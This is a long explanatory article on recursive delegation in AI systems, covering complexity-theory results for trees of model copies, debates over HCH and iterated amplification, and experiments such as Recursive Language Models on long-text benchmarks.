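- What was in cell p? The copy asks where the head was one step earlier. If it was somewhere else, cell p can't have changed, so the copy asks what was in cell p one step earlier. If the head was on cell p, the copy works out what the machine wrote there.
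- What symbol was under the head? The copy asks where the head was, and then what was in that cell.
- Does the machine accept the input? Starting from step 0, the copy asks for the state. If the machine has halted, the copy reports the result. Otherwise it asks a new copy to continue from the next step.

At step 0, a copy can read the answers off the input. For example, suppose a machine moves right along its tape, changing each 0 to a 1 and each 1 to a 0, and the tape starts as 0 1 1. A copy is asked what is in the first cell after two steps. It learns that the head was on the second cell after one step, so it asks a second copy what was in the first cell at that point. The second copy learns that the head started on the first cell and that the symbol there was 0, looks up the rule and replies "1". The first copy then gives the same answer.

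Each copy asks only a few questions, and every reply is a state, a symbol or a number no larger than about T. A context therefore has to hold only the input and a few numbers of about log T digits each.

Yang and colleagues give a second proof that is closer to the formula example. It uses alternating Turing machines, which can have two possible next steps at any point. In some states the machine accepts if either next step leads to acceptance, and in others only if both do. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that such machines, with memory of order S, solve exactly the problems that ordinary machines solve in time exponential in S. A copy can hold one full arrangement of the machine's memory, ask two more copies whether the possible next arrangements lead to acceptance, and combine their replies with "or" or "and".

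The formula's tree has only one more level than the formula has variables, but an alternating machine's tree can be exponentially deep, because the machine can pass through exponentially many arrangements before it halts. If the depth is only polynomial, the stack of paused contexts is only polynomially long, so an ordinary program with polynomial memory could work through the whole tree. A tree of short contexts therefore can't get beyond PSPACE unless its depth is more than polynomial.

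### Summarising instead of delegating

Many systems deal with a limited context by summarising. The model works until its context is nearly full, writes a compact summary, discards the rest and carries on. Yang and colleagues compare this with recursion:

| How the model works | What a context of order S can solve | If S is polynomial in the input length |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps everything in one context | At least everything that takes time S, and nothing that takes much more than S² | P |
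| It summarises in one context | Everything that takes memory S | PSPACE |
| It delegates to a fixed depth | Everything that takes memory S | PSPACE |
| It delegates to any depth | Everything that takes time exponential in S | EXPTIME |

Without summaries or calls to copies of itself, a model keeps everything it writes in its context, so the context length limits how many steps it can take. Summarising removes that limit, because the model can continue for any number of steps provided that the current state of its work fits in the summary.

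A single level of delegation is equivalent. In the proof, an outer context starts a worker, which imitates the Turing machine step by step. If a description of the machine's memory takes at most N tokens, the worker writes up to 2N steps, condenses the result to a new description of at most N tokens and returns it. The outer context passes that description to a fresh worker, so the system is in effect summarising through calls and returns. A worker holds about 3N tokens after writing its steps and about 4N after writing the new description. Total writing grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

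Yang and colleagues also prove that neither single-context methods nor recursion with a fixed number of levels can beat summarising. Deep recursion can, because no copy has to fit the whole state of the work into its context. When a copy needs to know what was in a cell, other copies recompute it.

The abstract's claim that deep recursion is strictly more powerful than summarising is slightly too strong, because it depends on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in the corresponding amount of memory. The advantage over a plain context without summaries doesn't depend on any such conjecture.

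More elaborate software wouldn't let the system solve harder problems. Yang and colleagues let the surrounding program use several models and tools, rewrite prompts and decide when to make a recursive call. As long as each call stores at most L symbols and the models and tools aren't themselves too powerful, the system can still solve only problems that are solvable in time exponential in L. The number of possible texts of up to L symbols is only exponential in L, and a repeated question always gets the same answer. An ordinary program could therefore list every possible question in a table and go through it repeatedly, filling in answers until nothing changes.

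The same argument applies to weak HCH if every message stays within a fixed polynomial length. Together with Hubinger's lower bound, this means that such a weak HCH can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. The argument fails for strong HCH because of pointers. Two copies may both read "What is the smallest element of #1?" while #1 stands for a different list for each copy, so the visible text no longer determines the answer. The copies can then draw on unlimited stored material, even though each reads only a little of it.

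### What the short contexts cost

The theorem limits only the active context. In the main construction, a question about step T leads to one about step T − 1, and so on down to the start, so a trillion-step computation can leave about a trillion contexts waiting. Even if each were only 100 tokens long, the software would have to store a hundred trillion tokens.

The amount of work is worse, because different copies keep asking the same questions. In the basic model, one branch can't use an answer that another has already found. Yang and colleagues show that the number of calls is at most a multiple of 4ᵀ, and for a computation of 20 steps, 4²⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. When T is exponential in S, the bound is doubly exponential in S.

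Storing each answer the first time would remove most of this waste. In the 20-step computation, the head can't move more than 20 cells in either direction, so there are fewer than a thousand different questions. Ought's *Patchwork* already reuses stored steps in this way. But the model that Yang and colleagues analyse doesn't include a store, and even with one, the work still grows at least in proportion to T, so a trillion-step problem remains hard. Reusing answers makes the tree about as slow as an ordinary program for the same job, to within a polynomial factor.

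The condition that S must be at least n also matters in practice. Every copy in the construction has the whole input in its context, so this kind of recursion doesn't help with a document too long to fit in that context. Yang and colleagues give the example of finding one fact hidden in a long text, where the difficulty is getting the right passage into the model's context. Pointers address this directly, as do systems that keep the prompt in a variable outside the context.

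All of these proofs assume that the copies make no mistakes. If each of the 2,097,151 copies in the formula example had a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance that none erred would be about 12 per cent. Some errors wouldn't affect the result, but the top copy couldn't tell which. Yang and colleagues point out that a long calculation in a single context can also go wrong, and that recursion at least discards a copy's faulty reasoning when it returns. But any wrong answer the copy returns is still passed up the tree. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes among its questions for new work how to bound the error of schemes in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones.

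Finally, the theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training would find it. Current language models are neural networks called transformers, and the proofs use a simplified version that attends only to the best-matching positions in the text. Yang and colleagues trained models to follow recursive procedures for logic puzzles and a small version of Go, but on worked examples from programs that could already solve those problems.

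The proof has the same requirement. It builds a separate transformer for each problem and encodes in its weights the rules of a program that solves the problem. The copies then divide up the steps of this known program. Someone comparing two transit system designs has no such program and would first have to work out the steps.

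## Which questions resist being broken up?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who debated these proposals with Christiano at length, offered translation as an example of a skill that can't be divided among copies. Someone who has read many English phrases alongside their French translations has built up a model of how one language maps onto the other. A skilled translator can usually say what a French sentence means, but not how she arrived at the meaning. If she can use her model but not inspect it, she can't break the translation into parts for copies to work on.

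Many other questions can be broken up. One defender of HCH gave the example of deciding where to buy a house. Some copies each check one feature of one neighbourhood, such as its safety or its price per square foot. Others combine these findings into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and the rest compare the verdicts in pairs until one neighbourhood remains. The person at the top knows how to split this question because she would do much the same herself if she had the time, whereas the translator doesn't know of any such steps.

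### Translating without reading the sentence

Christiano agreed that some human abilities can't be taken apart, but proposed splitting the tasks anyway. In his proposal for interpreting a sentence, no copy reads the whole sentence. The copies ask what a phrase could mean and whether it is likely to be an idiom. If it isn't, they ask which grammatical rule produced it and how that rule combines the meanings of its parts.

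The French sentence "Elle m'a posé un lapin" means "She stood me up", but a copy that sees only "un lapin" will reply "a rabbit". The tree gets the meaning right only if some copy receives the whole phrase "poser un lapin", suspects an idiom, and knows or can look up what it means. Tone is harder to get right, because it may depend on every word in the sentence at once and no dictionary lists it.

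Christiano expected translation quality to fall. He wrote that after enough rounds of amplification, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He called the agent at the bottom of such a system an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries.

He thought this loss might be acceptable if the impoverished agent were still universal, meaning that enough copies of it, suitably arranged, could become arbitrarily capable. Universality doesn't require the group to know everything a person knows. A group that knows no French can't invent the language, but it might learn to use dictionaries, human translators and past examples well, and store what it learns. The concern is that the group might instead get stuck at some level of ability, however many copies joined it.

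One reader raised a different difficulty, that solving a task through explicit reasoning might be harder than doing it directly. In 2018, machine learning could already produce translators, but not systems that translated by applying linguistics. Language models have since become good at explaining idioms and grammar, so translation is a weaker example than it was. A better example now, from the same discussion, is predicting a property of a molecule. A model may learn to do this directly from measurements, whereas copies that reason from physics would have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, which seems much harder to learn.

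Christiano replied that the copies don't need to do the simulation and should instead find whatever structure lets an ordinary trained model make the prediction. If there is no such structure, only a rule that happens to work, someone has to argue separately that the rule is safe to use. He also accepted that careful reasoning has limits. For example, anyone trying to work out a random circuit of twenty logic gates inside a black box eventually has to guess and check.

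He kept working on translation. In *“Unsupervised” translation as a safety problem* (2020), he wrote that such problems gave some researchers good reason to doubt that anyone could align machine learning systems at scale, and that they had become the main focus of his conceptual work.

### How much each copy can see

How much a group of copies loses by splitting a task depends on how much each copy can read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguished two versions of the scheme that readers had been confusing. It used "overseer" for the person or model whose judgment the tree of copies amplifies.

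A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, reads as much of the material as it can in that time, and applies ordinary common sense. A low-bandwidth overseer receives only messages from a fixed, finite set, and this limit covers both the questions it gets and the replies to its own questions. It passes on everything else by pointer, unread. Christiano wanted low bandwidth for security, because an attacker can do less with a short message. He felt fairly safe with about 10⁸ possible messages and unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders worked out roughly how much a copy could see at each size:

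| What the copy sees | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in sixteen shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Freely chosen words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

Within a fixed size limit, typical text can be longer than freely chosen words because most word sequences never occur in it. Even so, at the smaller size limit, a copy may never see a full sentence.

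Saunders concluded from these limits that if the set of messages is finite, someone could write down the person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. So anyone who doubts that a lookup table, consulted many times, could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. At thirty seconds per response, a table for Christiano's billion queries would take about 4,000 years of full-time work to write. A large organisation could manage that, but nobody could write a table with 10³⁰ entries.

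The table leaves out knowledge that people can use only when they see a whole problem. It also forces people to solve some problems earlier. A high-bandwidth overseer can read a summary of a difficult decision and choose sensibly without a theory of how to decide, but in a low-bandwidth tree, someone must already have found an explicit procedure that works in tiny steps. Saunders therefore thought it misleading to describe the low-bandwidth version as a machine that learns to reason from humans, since humans would first have to make their reasoning explicit and the machine would learn that.

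A procedure for breaking up a question can also look harmless but wrongly change the task. Saunders split the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The system now optimises for an approximate description of the user's values, which may be mistaken, and no copy is assigned to check with the user.

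Christiano had some evidence that seeing small parts of an image can be enough to recognize what it shows. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about the contents of an image that the judge can't see. One debater might claim that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at a 60-degree angle. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that copies could classify images by following the same claims in reverse, starting from the pixels.

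A commenter under Saunders's post objected that this works only for differences that people can put into words. Most people can tell two similar faces apart in photographs but can't explain how. The game is also weaker evidence for what the copies can do than it seems, because the debaters have seen the picture and know which lines to mention, while copies that start from the pixels have to find the ears first.

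Saunders became more nervous about whether the whole approach would work because he understood Christiano to consider low bandwidth the most promising answer to the security problem. In a later discussion, one participant thought a low-bandwidth system was unlikely to keep up with ordinary machine learning, while another recalled that Christiano had been evenly divided between the low- and high-bandwidth versions.

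### A small core for all reasoning

If a low-bandwidth agent is universal, enough copies of it could reproduce reasoning of any sophistication using only its lookup table. Christiano called such a set of simple questions a "core" for reasoning. If humans are universal, a large core must exist, because it could consist of every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. He thought that finding a small one would require a better understanding of intelligence.

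For computation, small cores are easy to find. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of one kind of gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Copies that knew only the four rows of that gate's table could run any program, given pointers and enough calls, but someone would have to supply the program. The same is true of the results on trees of copies and complexity classes. A core for reasoning would also have to let the copies work out a procedure for a question nobody has prepared them for, and notice when the procedure isn't working.

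Christiano expected the core to be something closer to a method that automates how people come to answer hard philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational decision is correct, than to a set of answers. He thought that finding the core would suit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the theoretical foundations of intelligent agents. He put the chance at about 50 per cent that amplification, if it worked well, would use an explicit core that people understood rather than a messy one learned from humans.

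Nobody has demonstrated a small core. To do so, someone would have to write down the questions and responses, then show that they also handle tasks the author didn't have in mind. Even a complete example of one demanding task was hard to find. One commenter under Saunders's post had asked Christiano for fully worked examples of meta-execution and found his reply too sketchy. The commenter was reluctant to try it alone because they expected to get stuck and not know whether the cause was too little effort, too little skill, a bad split several levels up, or an impossible task.

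Another commenter, who liked explicit reasoning more than most people do, came to expect that the tasks would be tiny and so would need an enormous amount of structure above them, parts of which might be nearly incomprehensible to humans. Another suggestion was to have a high-bandwidth tree search for the core, in case unaided people aren't clever enough to find it. People would then have to trust the high-bandwidth tree at least once.

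### Finding a mistake in a tree

A core might handle every question and still contain errors. Wei Dai asked how a tree would recover if the human had misunderstood a word, or if linguists as a profession were wrong about some concept. When an ordinary translation model translates a sentence badly during training, the training algorithm calculates how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. In amplification, the human stays the same, and there is no obvious way to tell which of the many small answers caused the bad translation.

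Saunders suggested running the question several times with different approaches, but agreed that this wouldn't help when every run shares the same misunderstanding. He then proposed giving the copies background knowledge that the system could correct. For example, if the system knocks over a vase because no copy had the information that vases break, it adds that fact to the background knowledge, where the next copy that looks up vases will find it.

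The difficult step is discovering that a missing fact about vases was the cause. Saunders imagined the copies working backwards from a final answer they know to be wrong. They would ask how each reply beneath it would have to change to make the answer right, then do the same one level down. Each pass would take about as many calls as the original run, and several might be needed.

Wei Dai answered with the example of an ambiguous sentence. The French word "glace", for instance, can mean a mirror or an ice cream. One branch of the tree estimates how likely the first meaning is in context, and another does the same for the second. If the tree wrongly outputs "ice cream", one estimate was too high or the other too low, but either error could result from thousands of small judgments. A programmer debugging translation software can use her own feel for the language to check whether any intermediate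 result makes sense, but copies that see only fragments have no such feel for it.

This objection applies mostly to low-bandwidth copies. A high-bandwidth copy can read the whole sentence, see that a shop is selling furniture, and check whether the branches took that into account. Meta-execution also makes mistakes easier to trace than Wei Dai's example suggests, because one copy can ask another how it reached its reply. But the records show only what each copy did, and someone still has to recognise which step was a mistake.

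Christiano wanted the system to respond to a failure by adding the case to a store of experience, not by repairing the tree in this way. It would then rely on whatever mechanism makes decisions from that store. He wanted it to make fewer errors than a system trained by trial and error, rather than make the same errors and correct them afterwards. He was wary of searching for the best-performing tree, since that would bring back the usual problems of machine learning.

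Wei Dai asked what would happen if the human lacked a concept, such as implicature (what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning). The tree would have to invent the concept, which sounds like doing science. If supporters may assume that the tree can do science, no example can count against the scheme, because they can always answer that the tree will invent whatever it lacks. Christiano replied that a system trained by trial and error has some mechanism that doesn't depend on scientific research, and that amplification should use the same one. He didn't say what the mechanism was, so his reply doesn't resolve Wei Dai's complaint.

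### The case from real organisations

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several technology start-ups, argued in 2022 that companies and governments split up problems every day, so people already know how badly it works. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were kinder, but its substance doesn't depend on the tone.

Defenders of HCH often say that a tree of copies would avoid the office politics of a real bureaucracy. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, and that their organisations are dysfunctional anyway. He blames a shortage of good interfaces, meaning ways to divide a problem so that the people on each side don't need to know much about the other side's work. Assembly lines have them, but someone had to find each one, and people are bad at finding new ones even though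 anyone who could do it reliably could make a lot of money.

Wentworth gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract, where the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. An owner who is also an expert in contract law will usually get a better contract than the pair will. People haven't closed this gap, despite having had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to do so.

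A commenter who had worked on hardware projects argued that adding people doesn't solve the problem. Ten engineers can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. For example, someone has to know about both lasers and algorithms to see when a different algorithm is the best fix for a problem with a laser. The commenter expected the project to collapse if a hundred engineers each had a tenth of the time.

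Wentworth thought no amount of delegation would fix two of the failures. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who could judge the experts either, so asking a copy doesn't help. If the person at the top words the question badly, everyone below may answer the wrong question well, because only the person at the top knows what they meant. He also pointed to an experiment by Ought in which people struggled to build on each other's notes.

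### How defenders of HCH answer

Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth had generalised too quickly from companies to copies. Economic theories of why firms and markets are inefficient assume participants want different things. If everyone has the same goals, most of the inefficiency in those theories disappears.

Wentworth answered that people with the same goals still have to find out what others know. Prices, for instance, carry information about costs as well as motivating people. Another commenter supported this with a story from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The residents had trusted each other to be honest from the start, so distrust can't explain why they spent hours each week negotiating what each of them was allowed to do. Most of the negotiation stopped when they started charging one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus.

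Wei Dai granted the point but noted that work that exhausts a household might not matter in a tree with unlimited free labour. Wentworth's best evidence against this was the start-ups he had worked at, where about twenty people mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. This counts against the claim that shared goals are enough but doesn't show what unlimited labour could do.

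Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a stronger reply. He argued that developers use the same model for every position in the tree, so they need to work out an elaborate way of cooperating only once, whereas a human organisation has to teach it to every new employee. Wentworth accepted this. Shah also argued that a hundred rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents. Wentworth found this less convincing because, in his experience, bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

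Other replies concern how the copies could catch mistakes. One defender suggested that the person at the top should forward a hard question unaltered, instead of splitting it, to many teams that try different approaches and criticise each other. Because copies in strong HCH persist, a copy that finds its question ambiguous can ask whoever wrote it what they meant. It can also follow a pointer to the writer's context to see what the question was for. The tree could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on checks like these, a larger share than any company could devote to them.

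Wentworth objected that such replies always took the form "the humans can just do X", with a different X for each problem. If the scheme depended on the humans doing all these things, he wanted the full list in advance. He argued that access to HCH wouldn't help them compile it, because nobody can tell that a tree has overlooked a question without already knowing the question. The defender replied that the scheme includes a human because no one can write such a list, and that a carefully chosen team with a couple of weeks and access to HCH would probably think of whatever was needed.

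The checks answer much of the complaint about bad interfaces, but only for copies that can read a fair amount. A copy that can read only seven words at a time gains little from a pointer to its parent's context, because it would have to split up the task of understanding that context too. Redundancy doesn't correct a mistake that every copy makes, as Saunders conceded to Wei Dai. The defender also admitted that a trained system wouldn't have the resources for structures as elaborate as HCH allows, so Wentworth's argument is more serious for systems that someone might build.

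Wentworth was less hostile to copying than his rant suggests. He objected to organising the copies as a tree, but thought that a group of copies of himself would do fine if they could form small teams, argue on forums and offer rewards for solutions.

### Which disputes experiments could settle

No experiment can establish universality, because it is a claim about every question and any number of copies. Success on a hundred tasks doesn't show that the next will succeed, and failure on a task may only mean that nobody found the right way to split it. An explicit core with a convincing argument that it is sufficient would establish universality, but a long search that finds no such core wouldn't refute it. Wentworth's worry about overlooked questions is also one of principle, and he recognised that it applies as much to a person thinking alone as to a tree of copies.

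Other disagreements are about measurable facts. Researchers could have a group translate the same texts with windows of forty, seven and two words, and see how fast the quality drops as the window shrinks. They could test Shah's argument by giving many runs of one language model a shared protocol and comparing them with a single run that gets the same total computation. For the error-correction dispute, they could plant one false answer in a tree of a thousand calls, tell the copies only that the final answer is wrong, and count how many more calls the copies need to find the planted answer.

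Experiments that give each person fifteen minutes are also evidence about the low-bandwidth version, in which each copy sees only a few words at a time. Saunders pointed out that if people with fifteen minutes can't split a task, these copies can't either. Success is weaker evidence, because someone still has to show that each fifteen-minute piece can be split further.

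## How well has recursive delegation worked in experiments?

Researchers have tried recursive delegation on very long texts and on problems that take many steps of reasoning. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other, because the copies have different work to do. With long texts, they might answer a question about a thousand documents, and mostly have to find and read the right passages. A reasoning problem, such as a logic puzzle, may fit on one page, and the copies have to split up the thinking.

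### Five toy tasks without an answer key

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested the first trained version of recursive delegation on five reasoning tasks. In one, the model receives a table that sends each of 64 items to an item in the same table, and it must find where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. The hand-written program that replaced the human splits 37 moves, for example, into 18, another 18, and one more. It queries the model for each set of 18 and looks up the last move in the table. The other four tasks are working out a variable from a chain of definitions, measuring distances in a network, finding which of several separate networks contains a point, and adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern.

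The model learned all five tasks without being given the correct answers to whole questions. It learned almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

The training called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because a second model learned to imitate the program and did most of the splitting. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. If people had to do the work instead, a small team could split 20,000 questions but couldn't answer tens of millions.

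The results show that the cycle of amplification and distillation can be stable when questions are split correctly. Accuracy fell somewhat at each level, because answering a question at one depth requires several right answers from the depth below. The program always had a correct method for splitting the question, so the experiment couldn't test Wei Dai's and Wentworth's doubts.

### People who each saw one part

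Ought ran experiments between 2018 and 2020 that split problems among several people. In one, programmers took short turns at the same problem, each continuing from the code and notes the previous one had left. They often struggled, as Wentworth pointed out.

In another experiment, Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether the step was valid. Combining the judgments exposed some of the arguments for false claims, because one step looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about a step's validity, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

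The film experiment was easier than HCH in one respect, because someone who knew the review had already divided each argument into steps, so its poor reliability is discouraging. However, Ought expected clearer guidelines, more types of evidence and larger trees to help, and we can't tell from a few experiments whether the method of splitting was bad or the task can't be split.

### A prompt that the model doesn't read

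Language models made larger experiments cheap. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, introduced the best-known current version, which they designed for long texts. A recursive language model (RLM) is an ordinary language model with software around it. From the outside it works like any other model, taking a prompt and returning an answer. Inside, it goes through these steps:

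1. The software opens a session in the programming language Python and stores the user's entire prompt in a variable. It adds a function that sends a question to another model and returns the reply.
2. The main model, called the root, sees the prompt's length, a short piece from its beginning, and instructions for reaching the rest.
3. The root writes code. The code might print a passage, search for a word, or cut the prompt into pieces and ask another model about each piece.
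4. The software runs the code and keeps the results in variables. It shows the root only the length and the beginning of whatever the code printed.
5. The root writes more code and repeats the process until it has stored an answer in a variable called Final. The software returns the contents of that variable to the user.

Suppose the prompt contains 500 questions, and the user wants every pair in which one question is about a person and the other is about a place. After cutting the prompt into separate questions, the root could write:

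```
labels = []
for q in questions:
    labels.append(ask("Is this about a person, a place or neither? " + q))
```

These three lines make 500 calls, each of which reads one question. The root doesn't have to read the questions or the labels. A few more lines of ordinary code check all 124,750 pairs and keep those that match. The code builds the answer in a variable, so the answer can be longer than anything the root could write out itself.

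In many earlier systems, a model had to write every sub-question in its own output, so it could ask only a few. With the loop, the root's context limits only how many times it can write code. If each round added 2,000 tokens, a model with a 272,000-token window, such as GPT-5, would have room for about 136 rounds, each of which could start thousands of calls.

The variable works like a pointer in meta-execution, but the other rules are much looser. The root can print any passage, and a sub-call can contain as much text as the other model can hold, so the copies are high-bandwidth in Saunders's sense. In the GPT-5 experiments, the root was GPT-5 but the sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini to save money, so the models weren't exact copies.

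### Separating storage from recursion

Unlike an ordinary model, an RLM keeps the prompt outside its context and can call other models. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of these two differences separately by changing the recursion depth. At depth 0, the root model has the stored prompt and can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, which can't delegate further. At depth 2, it can call RLMs that can themselves call ordinary models. Depth 3 adds another level of RLMs.

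They used four benchmarks:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files, with 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens per question.
- BrowseComp+ has questions whose answers have to be pieced together from several of 1,000 documents, which contain 6 to 11 million tokens.
- OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of a 131,000-token text and then count or compare the results.
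- OOLONG-Pairs asks about pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens. Its score falls both when the answer omits correct entries and when it includes wrong ones.

The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets. OpenCode is a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files and runs commands. Here it also used GPT-5 and was given the text in a file. Its costs were not available.

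| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
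| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp+, most of the improvement comes from storing the text in a variable. The questions depend on a small part of the text, which the model can find by searching with code. GPT-5 alone scores zero on BrowseComp+ because the documents don't fit in its context window. Storing them in a variable raises the score to 88, and recursion adds at most four more points. On CodeQA, storage adds 34 points and recursion at most eight.

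The pattern is reversed on OOLONG, where storage without recursion (depth 0) lowers the score from 44 to 36 and one level of recursion raises it to 56. Ordinary code can't identify a sentence's topic, so the root has to rely on keywords at depth 0, but with recursion it can have a sub-call read the sentence.

OOLONG-Pairs is the best evidence for recursion. Storage raises the score from 0.1 to 43.9, and each further level raises it again, up to 76.0. The text would fill only about an eighth of GPT-5's context window, so the base model's failure has little to do with running out of room. The task is hard because the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. In the example of the 500 questions, the copies supply 500 labels and the code handles the pairs.

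Recursion also isn't enough without external storage for the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that could run code and make sub-calls but had the whole prompt in its context. It scored 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs and 40.0 on OOLONG, while an RLM at depth 1 scored 58.0 and 56.0.

The smaller differences in the table mean little. OOLONG has 50 tasks, so one task is worth two points, and depths 1 to 3 are practically tied. All the CodeQA scores are multiples of two, which suggests that it also has 50 questions. If so, the drop from 66 at depth 2 to 58 at depth 3 is a difference of four questions. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 queries, but its score rises at every depth. It isn't obvious why a third level should help, because one level is enough to label every entry.

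OpenCode's results on the other three benchmarks weaken the case for recursion. It beats every recursion depth on BrowseComp+ and comes within six points of the best depth on CodeQA and OOLONG. Claude Code, a similar agent running Claude Opus 4.1, scored 62, 84, 48 and 6.5 on the four benchmarks with the text in a file. Zhang and colleagues report that their method at depth 1 has a median advantage of 13 per cent over Claude Code. However, the results range from a tie on CodeQA to a score about nine times as high on OOLONG-Pairs, and the two systems used different underlying models. For most questions about long texts, a coding agent with the text in a file does about as well, but recursion helps when the answer depends on many small judgments about meaning.

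### Costs and failures

Each question cost far less than the calculations for complete trees would suggest, because the root chooses which parts of the text to ask about. Zhang and colleagues estimate that feeding all the BrowseComp+ documents to GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question. The RLM at depth 1 averaged $0.99, since its code narrows the set of documents before any model reads them. On OOLONG-Pairs, recursion halved the cost, from $0.69 at depth 0 to $0.33 at depth 1.

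The cost of individual runs varied widely. At depth 2, the average OOLONG run cost $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few runs must have been very expensive. The typical RLM run cost less than a typical call to GPT-5 alone, but the average was higher because some runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. Runs were also slow because the software waited for each call to finish before starting the next.

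This design has no equivalent of meta-execution's budgets. When Zhang and colleagues switched from GPT-5 to Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, it made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks until they added a warning to its instructions. They leave the problem of rapidly growing sub-call costs to future work. A budget shared among the calls would at least have limited the waste.

Deeper recursion didn't reliably help Qwen3-Coder:

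| Recursion depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The average of the four scores falls only slightly, from 43.2 at depth 0 to 41.5 at depth 3, but the BrowseComp+ score rises by 23 points and the CodeQA score falls by 22. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors. From depth 2 onwards, the models that the root calls also have to write code, so errors can occur in more places and spoil more answers. This doesn't explain the gain on BrowseComp+.

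Some failures were unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Models sometimes gave their plan as the final answer. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, struggled because it wasn't good enough at programming. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder on unrelated tasks, and its scores on the four benchmarks rose by a median of 28.3 per cent. They trained it mainly to be a better root, because they assumed that answering a sub-question takes no special skill.

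How the root first splits a question also matters. GPT-5 did better on OOLONG when its instructions included an example of a good split, even if the example came from a different kind of task. It often recovered from a bad first attempt, but a good first attempt still made success more likely. Part of the skill of splitting therefore comes from the people who write the instructions. Roy and colleagues' results with a fixed planner support the same conclusion.

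### Harder reasoning with a newer model

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on LongCoT-mini, a 2026 long-reasoning benchmark whose problems are made of smaller problems that depend on one another. They set the recursion depth to 1 and used GPT-5.2, the best performer in the benchmark's original paper. In a third condition, they added hints about how to break up the problems.

| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
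|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM solved far more chess and logic problems than GPT-5.2 alone but lost most of its ability in maths and computer science. With hints, it recovered those losses and did slightly better than GPT-5.2 alone. So in these subjects a strong model could use a suitable way of dividing a problem but often failed to find one, which is close to Wentworth's complaint about human organisations. Here, though, general instructions fixed the failure, without a new organisation for every problem.

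The large gains in chess and logic may not be due to delegation. An RLM can run code, and a short program can check chess moves or work through logical possibilities without calling another model. The comparison doesn't include an RLM at depth 0, so it can't show how much the sub-calls added.

GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.2 are both weaker than the best models of late 2026. A newer model might split problems better or might need delegation less, and these results don't show which effect is larger.

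### Logic puzzles and Go on a small board

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, the source of the theorem on context and time, Yang and colleagues trained models to use recursion on two reasoning tasks. The first was SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. They gave the model the conditions as puzzles in ordinary language.

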